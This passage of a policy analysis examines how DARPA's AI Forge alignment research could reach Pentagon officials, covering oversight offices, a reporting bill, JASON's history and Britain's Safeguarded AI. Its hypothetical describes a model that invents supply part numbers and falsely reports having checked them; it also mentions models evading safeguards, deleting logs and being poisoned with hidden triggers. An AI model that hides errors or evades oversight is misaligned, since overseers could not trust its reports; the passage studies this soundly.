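The same under secretary is the obvious person to receive a warning. The Department of Defense's *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (USD(R&E))* (2020) makes this official responsible for advising the Secretary on research, engineering and developmental testing (tests that engineers run while they can still change a design). The under secretary also approves the test plans of certain programs, assesses the technical risks of the largest purchases, and advises the Department's acquisition chief on whether to proceed with them. A DARPA finding could be used directly in these risk assessments.

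A commercial language model may never get an assessment, however, because assessments are for very large programs that pass through formal decision points. The Department's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth at most $200 million each (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The under secretary also has reasons to prefer favorable assessments, because the January memo makes the same official responsible for removing obstacles and delivering new technology quickly.

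The director of operational test and evaluation is more independent. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons. The director reports to the Secretary and to Congress, and oversees tests in which ordinary troops use the equipment in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapons program has had to wait for the director's report before going into full production, which makes the director the closest thing the Department has to an outside examiner who can delay a purchase.

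Congress designed that law for aircraft and ships, which are built once and then produced in large numbers. When a vendor replaces a language model every few months, there is no comparable point at which to wait for a report. The Secretary also cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

### The AI office

The Department's AI office has the broadest responsibility for AI already in use. It was known as CDAO until November 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office following an executive order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that only the name has changed. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that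 experts have since urged the office to tell the public as much about its work as it used to.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) confirms that the head of this office has principal responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the Department, including overseeing "Responsible AI", the Department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. That month, the office had filled only three of its ten positions for responsible AI, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

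Of the 64 measures in the Department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. A working council that was supposed to discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the staff had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. That explanation is reasonable, but the council would not have met to discuss any warning it received during those months.

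Congress has since given the office a stronger mandate. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, puts the office's head in charge of a team from across the Department. The team must create a standard way to assess AI models and a process for reviewing and approving their uses. The assessment method is due by June 1, 2027, and the Secretary must have used it on every major AI system by January 1, 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year and connects to an information system whose compromise could do serious harm. Systems still in research don't count as major.

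A process for approving uses implies that someone can refuse them. But the law doesn't require anyone to withdraw a system that does badly in its assessment, and one of the team's stated purposes is to enable rapid development and purchasing. The under secretary for research and engineering has a seat on the team, while DARPA will get one only if the Secretary adds it. The team closes at the end of 2030, but the Secretary must first choose a successor to take over its duties, so someone should still be responsible for this work in ten years, an assurance most DARPA programs lack.

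### Committees and boards

The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee has the job closest to advising on alignment. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the Secretary to establish it by April 1, 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. It is supposed to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, which Lawfare describes as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. Its tasks include forecasting AI progress, devising safeguards against misuse, and assessing whether people will be able to override such systems.

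Its members could act on a warning, because they include the second-in-command of nearly every military service. They are also busy generalists, so they will rely on others to judge whether a technical finding is sound. DARPA could do that well, but only if someone asks it to.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part of the report must be public. The law abolishes the committee on December 31, 2027. Even if it started on time, it will last at most 21 months, less than half as long as a four-year DARPA program. In a letter published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026), Senator Jim Banks stressed the committee's importance for competition with China.

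The Department also has a new outside panel of up to 40 experts, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. It covers many of the same subjects as the Defense Innovation Board, a civilian body created in 2016, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The new board gives independent advice and expects to meet four times a year, according to the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*.

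The board can take up a subject only when the Secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering assigns it in writing. It doesn't advise on individual purchases, and its advice goes to the Secretary through the under secretary. A board member who heard that a particular model was hiding errors could not put the matter on the agenda alone, because a Department official approves every agenda. The board will close in February 2028 unless the Department renews it. These terms are reasonable for a study of how to test AI, but poor for an urgent warning. JASON, an older group of scientists who advise the government, works outside this board.

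### A bill to make companies report problems

In October 2026 Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would make AI companies tell the Department about problems with their models. As Vincent describes it, the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any "concerning" behavior, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

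A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model. Those seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is material, so it could take months to decide that a strange result was material and still meet the deadline.

If it passes, the bill will fill a gap, because the vendor often knows the most about a model's failures. But it would require contractors to report, not university teams or DARPA managers. The bill, as Vincent describes it, also covers reporting and guidance rather than stopping an unsafe deployment. A House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 defense bill, published by the House Armed Services Committee, lists an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program for the whole Department, which sounds broader.

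### Following one finding through the Department

Suppose a university team with DARPA money is studying whether language models report their own mistakes. The team finds that one commercial model sometimes invents a part number when filling out a supply order, then writes that it has checked every number. Signals inside the model suggest that it detects the mismatch before it writes this. An Army supply command already uses the same model on a classified network. The table shows the steps for getting the finding to someone who could restrict or suspend that use.

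| Step | What makes it happen | Depends on goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| The team tells its program manager | Its agreement with DARPA requires progress reports | No |
| The manager realizes that the military may use the model, and passes the finding up | The manager's own judgment | **Yes** |
| DARPA's director tells the under secretary and the AI office | The charter's duty to report developments "as appropriate" | Partly |
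| The AI office works out which units use the model, and for what | Its Department-wide responsibility, if it has the staff and the records | Partly |
| The company lets testers confirm the finding on the version in use | Whatever access its contract happens to include | **Yes**, unless the contract requires it |
| The AI office urges the Army to restrict the model | Its general duty to oversee responsible AI, with no rule for this case | **Yes** |
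| The Army acts | Its authority over its own systems, with no duty to act on this finding | **Yes** |

The warning can get lost even if nobody in this chain behaves badly. The manager may not know which models the Army uses, or may want to see the result repeated first.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps marked "yes" succeeds 80% of the time and the other steps always succeed. If the steps are independent, the warning gets through with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Making one of the four compulsory would raise this to 0.8³, or about 51%. In practice the steps are not independent. A dramatic finding, such as a model deleting its own logs, would probably get through every time, while a subtle statistical finding, which is often the kind of evidence available about hidden errors, might fail at several steps.

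Delay can also make a finding easier to dismiss. If the process takes five months and the vendor updates the model in the fourth, the supply command can reply that the finding is about a version it no longer uses. Someone would then have to repeat the experiment, but DARPA may have stopped paying the team by then.

The team could bypass these officials by publishing its result, and a newspaper article might reach the Secretary faster. But the researchers may not know that the model is on a classified network, and an enemy would learn how to exploit the flaw as quickly as the Army learned of it. AI Forge offers a better route because defense agencies sit on one of its advisory boards and could hear about a result directly from the people who found it, though that would depend on who attended the meeting.

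The people at the end of the chain have the power to act. In May 2026 the Department left Anthropic out of its agreements for classified networks, after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. This suggests the Department can do without a leading vendor when its leaders care enough about an issue. They cared about restrictions on use, but it is harder to say what they would do about a model that invents part numbers at a modest rate.

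### Informal influence and ethics advisers

DARPA has more influence than its charter gives it. Its managers know the researchers, fund many of the experiments and can explain them to a general, which few people in the AI office have time to do. Some DARPA officials also move on to more powerful jobs. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the agency from 2012 to 2017, became President Biden's science adviser in 2022 and helped shape his administration's AI policy.

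This sort of influence can be faster than the formal steps above. A program manager who phones a friend in the AI office might settle in an afternoon what would otherwise take several months. But the friend may change jobs, and an official can ignore the call without breaking a rule or leaving a record. Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, had influence on AI policy through her White House job, which did not give DARPA a standing role.

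DARPA also takes advice on the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of its own work. It attaches lawyers, ethicists and other specialists to some programs, and in 2014 the National Academies published a study, at DARPA's request, on how to handle such questions in military research. The advisers are most useful early in a program. In a program on concealed errors, for example, an adviser might ask what an overworked supply clerk will do with a warning that is wrong nine times out of ten. The manager could then add real clerks to the experiment.

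ELSI advisers help DARPA do its research more responsibly, which is different from advising the Department on the systems it uses. They generally answer to the program they advise, and the manager can overrule them, as in ASIMOV. They have no reason to keep asking questions after the program ends. They could tell a manager that a finding should go to the Army, but they have no more authority than the manager to send it there.

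### Total Information Awareness

Congress stopped Total Information Awareness, the best-known case of a DARPA program ended over its wider effects. DARPA started the program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to look for signs of terrorist plots in huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases. DARPA said it was only developing tools and testing them on artificial or lawfully obtained data, but critics saw the beginnings of mass surveillance. The choice of John Poindexter to run the program added to the distrust, because the retired admiral had been convicted of lying to Congress, although an appeals court had since overturned the conviction.

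In February 2003, Congress demanded a detailed report and barred the use of the system on Americans without its specific approval, but allowed the research to continue. That September, Congress cut off the program's funding and closed the DARPA office that ran it. It let other agencies keep some of the tools for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex.

DARPA funded research on protecting personal data within the same program, and in early 2003 the Department set up an outside committee to advise on privacy. But the committee reported in March 2004, about six months after Congress had ended the program. Better advice in 2002 might have saved the useful parts of the program or persuaded DARPA not to start it.

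Congress could intervene in Total Information Awareness because DARPA had described its plans in public and journalists had read them. The case is sometimes taken as proof that the system of restraint works, and in a way it did work, but it relied on that publicity. Nobody outside the Department can read about the faults of a model on a classified network in the same way. Any senator could also understand the objection to Total Information Awareness. A legislator who hears that a model registers an error before outputting a denial will need a technical adviser to say whether that is alarming or routine.

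### What would a mandate cost DARPA?

There is a good argument for leaving DARPA's charter unchanged. AI companies would be much more careful about what they shared with AI Forge if DARPA could use that information to recommend ending their contracts. The military services might also become more guarded. DARPA needs them to adopt its technology, and few commanders would welcome a partner that also had to find fault with their equipment.

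The power to approve or reject AI systems would also conflict with DARPA's tolerance of failure. Most of its programs can miss their goals without much harm, because a failed experiment wastes only time and money. An office that clears AI systems for use has to be wrong far less often. After the first serious accident, investigators would ask why DARPA had approved the system, and its managers would become more cautious about approvals and might become more cautious about research too. Managers would also have a conflict of interest, since one who had spent four years developing a test would have a say in whether everyone must use it.

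The argument about partners is a little overstated. CAISI evaluates companies' models and still works with them, so companies will accept some scrutiny, at least from a body that can't cancel their contracts. The whole argument also applies much more to a power to halt systems than to a duty to report. If a program manager had to send any serious finding about a model in military use to the AI office within a week, DARPA would not have to judge whether the Army should keep using it. Companies would probably object, but they would know the rule before they joined.

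## Does military sponsorship bend the research toward deployment?

Military sponsorship probably tilts AI Forge toward deployment, mainly through the questions DARPA asks. DARPA hopes the program will speed up adoption, and in one research challenge it has decided that a risky technology is worth using. But it also asks for work on rare catastrophes and untrustworthy agents, and its publication rules for university research are fairly open. Stronger pressure comes from the Department's leaders, who want new models in use within a month and are fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use.

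### How honest research could still mislead

DARPA's charter makes it responsible for American technological superiority, so it has a reason to prefer research that helps the Department use AI sooner. Suppose two university teams study a language model that fills out supply orders. One proposes a monitor that would catch most invented part numbers. The other suspects that no available test can rule out errors the model hides, and wants to prove it. Both ideas are sound, but DARPA has a reason to prefer the monitor because it would let the Army use the model next year, whereas the proof would give the Army a reason to wait.

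If DARPA funded ten monitors and no such proof, the Department would get a misleading picture of how ready its models were, even if every published result were true and nobody suppressed anything. The researchers might not notice, because each team would see only its own successful project.

A sponsor can want faster adoption without biasing the research, because an office that can tell good models from bad ones can adopt the good ones sooner. Bias would show in how DARPA treats research likely to conclude that a system shouldn't be deployed. Its record here is better than a skeptic might expect. The DARPA-funded team that tested a simulated quadcopter concluded that nobody should deploy it near bystanders, and a member of an XAI team published a damaging critique of heat maps. But neither result threatened a system the Department was about to field, which would be a harder test.

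DARPA also develops the technology it wants to make trustworthy. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's spending under AI Next, a campaign begun in 2018, at more than $2 billion. The agency wanted machines to become "true partners" instead of tools, and a later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on whether people can trust them. Doing both kinds of work in one agency helps the engineers learn from each other, but it also gives DARPA a stake in whether the machines are judged trustworthy.

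### What the AI Forge documents assume

DARPA's hypothesis for the program is that research on interpretability, control and robustness "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies." In its launch announcement, DARPA says it also aims to prepare for "meaningful human control" over more capable systems. These aims are compatible as long as researchers keep finding ways to control the systems. If they found that nobody can yet control a certain kind of agent, DARPA would have to choose between faster adoption and human control, and it doesn't explain how it would choose.

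DARPA has already decided in favor of continual learning, in which systems keep learning from new data while in use. It argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. An enemy could exploit a continually learning system by feeding it bad data, gradually making it worse or planting a hidden trigger. DARPA calls these vulnerabilities "profound" but holds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks teams to fix the vulnerabilities.

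That may be right for a system that has to recognize new radar signals every day. It is more doubtful for the supply model, which could wait a month for a tested update. In a neutral challenge, DARPA would ask which missions justify the risk. Under the current wording, a team that suspects very few of them do has no obvious way to compete for the money. None of the titles in the second cycle mentions continual learning, so DARPA may have dropped the question or folded it into a broader one.

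Two of the control challenges also favor deployment. DARPA wants to contain agents "without degrading mission effectiveness" and to correct them "without degrading mission performance". This is a sensible goal, because operators tend to switch off safeguards that get in their way, but as a strict condition it would rule out the simplest safeguard, letting the agent do less. DARPA does accept some trade-offs. It expects that checking every action in advance would cause too much delay, and suggests that only high-stakes actions wait for approval.

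Other parts of the same document suggest that DARPA cares about caution as well as speed. It asks for ways to contain untrustworthy agents and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. It also wants measures of robustness credible enough to support "high-stakes certification and deployment decisions", and such measures could also support a decision not to deploy.

The second cycle is similarly mixed. Its challenge on controlling autonomous research favors caution, but the assurance group, as GovSignals lists it, is framed around whether researchers can "justify continued trust" in a system, though it could equally well be framed around when to withdraw that trust.

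The companies' role is at least as worrying as DARPA's wording. DARPA tells them that by joining AI Forge they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems", which means they would help design the tests that their own products will have to pass.

### Can the teams publish bad news?

A DARPA instruction (2015) gives universities more freedom to publish than one might expect from a military agency. It requires no release review for "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. DARPA can make an exception only if its deputy director approves and the restriction appears in the contract or grant, so a university can see the restriction before it signs.

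Applied research can lose the exemption if it is likely to reveal how military systems perform and the agreement records the restriction. Program managers also review projects from time to time for possible classification. Work outside the exemption goes through a technical review, a security review, and a review by the communications staff, who check that it fits the Department's objectives and policies. The communications staff could object to a paper showing that a model in use is unsafe. The instruction expires after ten years unless DARPA renews it, so the details may have changed since July 2025.

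AI Forge projects count as fundamental research, so a team should be free to publish an embarrassing result about a commercial model. It would be less free to publish a result about how the same model handles real orders on a military network, because that could reveal how a military system performs. The findings that matter most to a deployment decision are the easiest to restrict. In its June request, DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified research and controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The question doesn't commit anyone to classified work, and the first cycle required none.

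The licensing rules favor openness too. According to GovSignals, the program encourages teams to release their work under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Teams may choose a similar license if the government approves. DARPA told universities that were unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. Open licensing lets outsiders check the tools that teams release, but a team whose method failed may have nothing to release.

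### Who is shut out

The eligibility rules that GovSignals lists for AI Forge are stricter than the publication rules.

| Who | Can they lead or co-lead a project? | Can they take part in another role? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a US university | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident at a US university | Yes, with extra forms and approval | Yes, with extra forms and approval |
| Researcher on an H-1B work visa | No | Yes, with extra forms and approval |
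| Company or independent laboratory | No | Yes, under a university and with approval |
| National laboratory or federally funded research center | No | No |

A foreign professor on a work visa could do most of the technical work on an interpretability project but couldn't be its official leader. DARPA's plan in June was stricter and would have limited all key researchers to citizens and permanent residents. Foreign students can take part, but each must complete a form, provide two identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. A small alignment group may prefer a funder with fewer requirements.

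The ban on federally funded centers is harder to understand. It also covers university-affiliated research centers, which do long-term work for the Department. Johns Hopkins University is on the list of participants, but its Applied Physics Laboratory, one of these affiliated centers, can't join even as a subcontractor. Neither can MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded center. Such laboratories have staff with security clearances who know how military equipment works, so they could help a team judge whether a flaw matters in practice. In June, DARPA had even asked universities to list their agreements with affiliated centers that could supply engineering help.

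These exclusions probably don't favor deployment. The centers depend heavily on government sponsors, so a university team may find it easier to deliver bad news. The exclusions may reduce AI Forge's knowledge of real systems more than its independence.

### The Department's 2026 strategy

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 puts much more weight on speed than the AI Forge documents do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed it to the heads of the defense agencies, among others, but didn't mention DARPA. He wants troops to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The under secretary who supervises DARPA set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that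 isn't in law.

An AI Forge project lasts 12 months. If a company releases a model on the day a project starts and the Department meets its 30-day target, troops will have been using the model for 11 months by the time the researchers demonstrate their results.

Hegseth's judgment that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment can also change what officials do with a finding. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe, *H* the harm from fielding an unsafe system, and *D* the cost of delaying a safe one. An official who wants to minimize the expected loss should field the system if

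pH < (1 − p)D, or p < D / (D + H)

With invented values of 9 for *H* and 1 for *D*, the official should field the system only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 10%. If the official's superiors decide that delay is three times as bad, the limit rises to 25%. If a team reports a 15% chance, the official should hold the system back under the first limit but can field it under the second, even though the research is the same.

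There is little sign that the strategy has changed DARPA's own agenda. DARPA published the first AI Forge challenges almost five months after the memo and still asked for work on misaligned agents and catastrophic failures. The strategy may yet affect which projects receive funding, but AI Forge has no published results to check.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the broader terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March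 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

That label lets the government exclude suppliers that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. That ruling stands for now, but on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree,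 because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Thayer (2026), supporting the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, reasonably argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic replies that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

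This dispute is about who decides how the military may use a model. DARPA didn't make the decision, so the dispute is very weak evidence about DARPA. It could still affect AI Forge indirectly, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its defense contracts over two restrictions may hesitate to tell defense agencies that its own model is unfit for some task. Whether companies will hold back is a guess.

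### Should alignment researchers take the money?

Supporters of DARPA funding, such as Rosenblatt and Berg, mostly argue that the work won't happen otherwise. Kraprayoon adds, in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, that slow bureaucratic processes could leave the government permanently behind. Some alignment researchers see AI Forge as a way to get their methods into military use. They reason that the Department will use AI with or without their help, and they would rather it had good tests. This argument is persuasive only if somebody acts on the test results, which is far from certain when the Department wants new models in the field within 30 days.

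Some researchers refuse military funding on principle. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about the dangers of advanced AI, moved to Canada in the 1980s partly because he didn't want Pentagon money. Better publication rules wouldn't satisfy researchers who, like him, object to the purpose of the work.

A second objection, similar to the complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is that alignment research makes systems look more trustworthy than they have been shown to be. A general who reads that a model has passed an "alignment" test might not ask whether it meets the standards for other safety-critical equipment. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating plainly which uses their test doesn't cover, but the general may not read that part.

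Money can also make people agreeable, as Jackel warned. A professor whose 12-month project is about to end and who hopes to win another has good reason to avoid offending the funder, though having a second funder would help.

The most difficult objection is that reliability research also strengthens weapons. Suppose a drone hits the wrong target on 10% of its missions, so commanders use it only 100 times a year and it makes 10 mistakes. Better assurance methods then help engineers cut the error rate to 2%. Commanders now trust the drone enough to use it 1,000 times a year, and it makes 20 mistakes, twice as many as before, even though each mission is safer.

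The result depends on what the 900 extra missions replace. If the military would otherwise have flown them with crewed aircraft that hit the wrong target 5% of the time, there would have been 10 + 45 = 55 mistakes, and the new drone has cut that to 20. If the 900 missions would not otherwise have happened, the research has made more killing possible, including of intended targets. Researchers can't control which happens.

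Refusing DARPA's money wouldn't keep published research out of weapons, because a manufacturer can read an NSF-funded paper just as easily. The sponsor has more influence over which problems researchers work on. A method for detecting hidden errors would mostly help a commander decide when not to rely on a model. But DARPA also wants groups of agents that can complete a mission after an enemy has taken over some of them, and the Department could use that directly in a swarm of armed drones.

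## Which arrangements could join DARPA's research to standing advice?

A permanent adviser outside DARPA, with a written right to see DARPA's results, looks like the best of four possible arrangements for the Department's own AI systems, but nobody has tried it. The records of the other three are all discouraging in some way. DARPA sponsored JASON, a group of independent scientists, for about 42 years, then dropped it in a dispute over who chose its members. Britain's version of DARPA runs a £59 million AI safety program that has changed course more than once and ends in 2027. CAISI, the civilian testing center, already does part of the job, but it has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

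| Design | Who appoints the advisers? | Who pays? | Who receives the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group at DARPA | The group itself, or DARPA | DARPA | DARPA's director |
| Permanent adviser entitled to DARPA's results | The Secretary, for a fixed term | Congress, through a separate budget line | The system's owner, the deputy secretary and Congress |
| DARPA-style agency outside defense | The agency's chief executive, who hires program directors | A civilian science budget | Nobody in particular, because the agency publishes tools for anyone to use |
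| CAISSI, using DARPA's methods | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | AI companies, agencies that buy AI, and the White House |

### An advisory group paid for by DARPA

JASON began in 1960 as a group of 40 to 50 scientists who spent six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, on problems that DARPA and other agencies brought them. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and member, told Physics Today (*JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract*, 2002) that working together for weeks made the group quite unlike a review committee. JASON's members chose their own successors and had security clearances, so they could study secret systems.

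In late 2001 DARPA, whose director Gizmodo identifies as Tony Tether, insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members refused because they decided that the three fell short of their standards. DARPA then canceled its $1.5 million contract with the group, and a spokesperson called JASON too focused on physics and unable to adjust to the world after the Cold War. Schwitters called that "nonsense", since JASON had already added biologists, chemists and computer scientists. Several members thought DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda.

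Representative Rush Holt sided with JASON, arguing in a letter to House leaders that members who owed their places to the Department would feel obligated to it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reprinted the letter in *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002).

DARPA's complaint does point to a real difficulty in getting advice on AI. JASON's members were all tenured professors, but many of the people who best understand advanced models work for the companies that sell them. A group of professors would lack some of that knowledge, and adding company employees would mean that some members advised on their employers' products. The group could fill part of the gap by admitting former employees, and it could take evidence from current ones without making them members. Neither step would require the sponsor to pick the members.

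The cancellation threatened the whole group because other agencies' money came through the same contract. JASON recovered when the Department's research and engineering office signed a $3.3 million agreement with it on May 10, 2002, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). JASON then had about 15 studies to do, roughly half of them classified.

Seventeen years later, the new sponsor dropped JASON too. In March 2019, two days before the contract expired, it canceled the competition for a new contract and offered to pay for a single study. That would have left other agencies with no contract through which to commission JASON, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, stepped in with a $5 million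 contract and later extended it, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

Congress then tried to make the arrangement permanent. It told the Department to use JASON "on an ongoing basis" and moved the contract to a different under secretary. The Department must give Congress 180 days' notice before ending the contract, according to AIP. In the *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019), negotiators said they expected one agreement that other agencies could also use. But the Department requested no money for JASON in the next budget, and the House had to add $3 million for its overhead, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation (2019) had already warned that forcing an indifferent office to sponsor JASON would be pointless, and that agencies interested in its work would make better sponsors.

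JASON is still active, and its latest known study shows both the value and the limits of its independence. In March 2026 it completed a report for Congress on the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, which it had also studied in 2006 and 2019. No DARPA program could follow one risk for 20 years. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports JASON's finding that the cores are "aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not call the weapons' performance into question. The finding was awkward for NNSA, which is spending heavily on making new cores, although JASON also encouraged it to keep building the capacity to produce them.

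NNSA first released JASON's unclassified summary with all the findings blacked out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the production plan, complained about this in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*. NNSA released the summary's text in August but still withholds the full report. JASON's control over its own membership protected what it wrote, but NNSA, which had an interest in the findings, still decided who could read them.

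DARPA also has its own study group, the Information Science and Technology group (ISAT), which it set up in 1987. ISAT brings together computing researchers from universities and companies to look for promising directions, and its studies can lead to new DARPA programs. It would be a good group to ask which alignment problems need research. But its role is to advise DARPA on what to fund, not to advise the Army on whether to trust a particular model.

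An AI version of JASON would cost $3 million, less than a tenth of one percent of DARPA's budget. It could easily fail if DARPA canceled its contract after a disagreement, which nearly ended JASON. Even if DARPA never interfered, the group would be advising the wrong agency. DARPA's charter allows advisory committees only for its own work, so a warning about an Army system would still depend on DARPA's director passing it on.

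### A permanent adviser with a right to DARPA's results

A second design leaves DARPA's charter and programs unchanged and creates a small permanent advisory office elsewhere in the Department. The Secretary would appoint its head for a fixed term, perhaps six years, and the head would hire the staff. DARPA would still choose teams and problems, and the office would work out what the results mean for systems in use.

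None of the Department's existing advisers has this combination of permanence, technical staff and access. For the office to be effective, Congress or the Secretary would have to put at least the following terms in writing. The time periods are suggestions, except the 180-day period, which comes from the JASON law.

1. Data: every DARPA award for AI research gives the adviser the team's code, test data and failed experiments within 30 days of each progress report. This right continues after the program ends.
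2. Systems: every contract for an AI model lets the adviser test the exact version in use, including on classified networks.
3. Replies: a system's owner has 30 days to accept a recommendation, reject it with written reasons or ask for more evidence. If the owner doesn't answer, the matter goes to the deputy secretary.
4. Urgent warnings: a team that finds a serious fault in a model the military may be using tells the adviser within three days, without needing its program manager's permission. The adviser alerts the system's owner and the deputy secretary within another day.
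5. Publication: somebody outside the criticized office decides what the public may read. The adviser also publishes a yearly count of warnings, replies and missed deadlines.
6. Survival: the office has its own line in the budget, and the Secretary gives Congress 180 days' notice before closing it or dismissing its head.

Under the present arrangements, a warning about the supply model that invents part numbers would get through about 41% of the time, if each of the four steps that depend on goodwill works 80% of the time. The new terms would turn three of those steps into duties: passing the finding on, letting testers confirm it, and recommending a restriction. Only the Army's decision to act would remain voluntary. If people follow each written duty 95% of the time, the chance becomes

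0.95³ × 0.8 ≈ 69%

These figures are invented, but they show that written rules could help a good deal without giving anyone the power to halt a system. The rules would also save time. If the adviser takes 30 days to confirm the finding and the Army takes its full 30 days to reply, the process lasts about nine weeks. The Army would then have answered the warning before a vendor replaced its model in the fourth month.

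False alarms could ruin this arrangement. Suppose DARPA's teams produce 200 findings a year, and four of them reveal a serious fault in a system in use. The teams flag 90% of the serious findings and mistakenly flag 10% of the rest. The adviser then receives about 23 warnings, of which fewer than four are real. If the adviser forwarded all of them, commanders would soon learn to send back a standard rejection. The office therefore needs enough engineers to repeat experiments, and it should label any urgent alert based on a result that nobody has confirmed.

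The history of JASON suggests a more serious objection: a law that creates an adviser can't make anyone want the advice. The Department could meet every deadline, reject every recommendation in two sentences and request no money for the office the following year. It has already halved the staff of its operational testing office, which has much stronger legal protection. Publishing the number of rejected warnings would help, because Congress could ask about them. It would also help to have a customer inside the Department that wants the answers, such as a command that has already had trouble with a model.

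### A DARPA-style agency outside defense

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a civilian agency that works much like DARPA. Its program directors choose an ambitious goal and pay outside teams to pursue it. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, created HACMS at DARPA. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024, and the agency's *Safeguarded AI* lists a budget of £59 million.

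The program's original aim was unusually close to AI policy. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, it was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which check what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. On a power grid, for example, an AI system might propose new settings along with a proof that they keep the risk of a blackout below a specified limit. A small, trusted piece of software would check the proof, and the settings would take effect only if the proof was valid.

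Engineers would therefore have to trust the mathematical model of the grid and the definition of a blackout, but not the AI that produced the proof. Ammann, who now directs the program, accepts that people must examine the model and the definition most carefully. If the model left out a failing transformer, a blackout could still happen despite a valid proof.

ARIA has since changed the program substantially. In November 2025 it canceled a competition for teams that would develop specialized AI to use the program's tools. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed abilities. Dalrymple had expected to choose no winners, and a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Fisher's predecessor as chief executive agreed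 to this during a call shortly before applications closed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for developing the specialized AI, nearly a third of the program's budget, to the tools.

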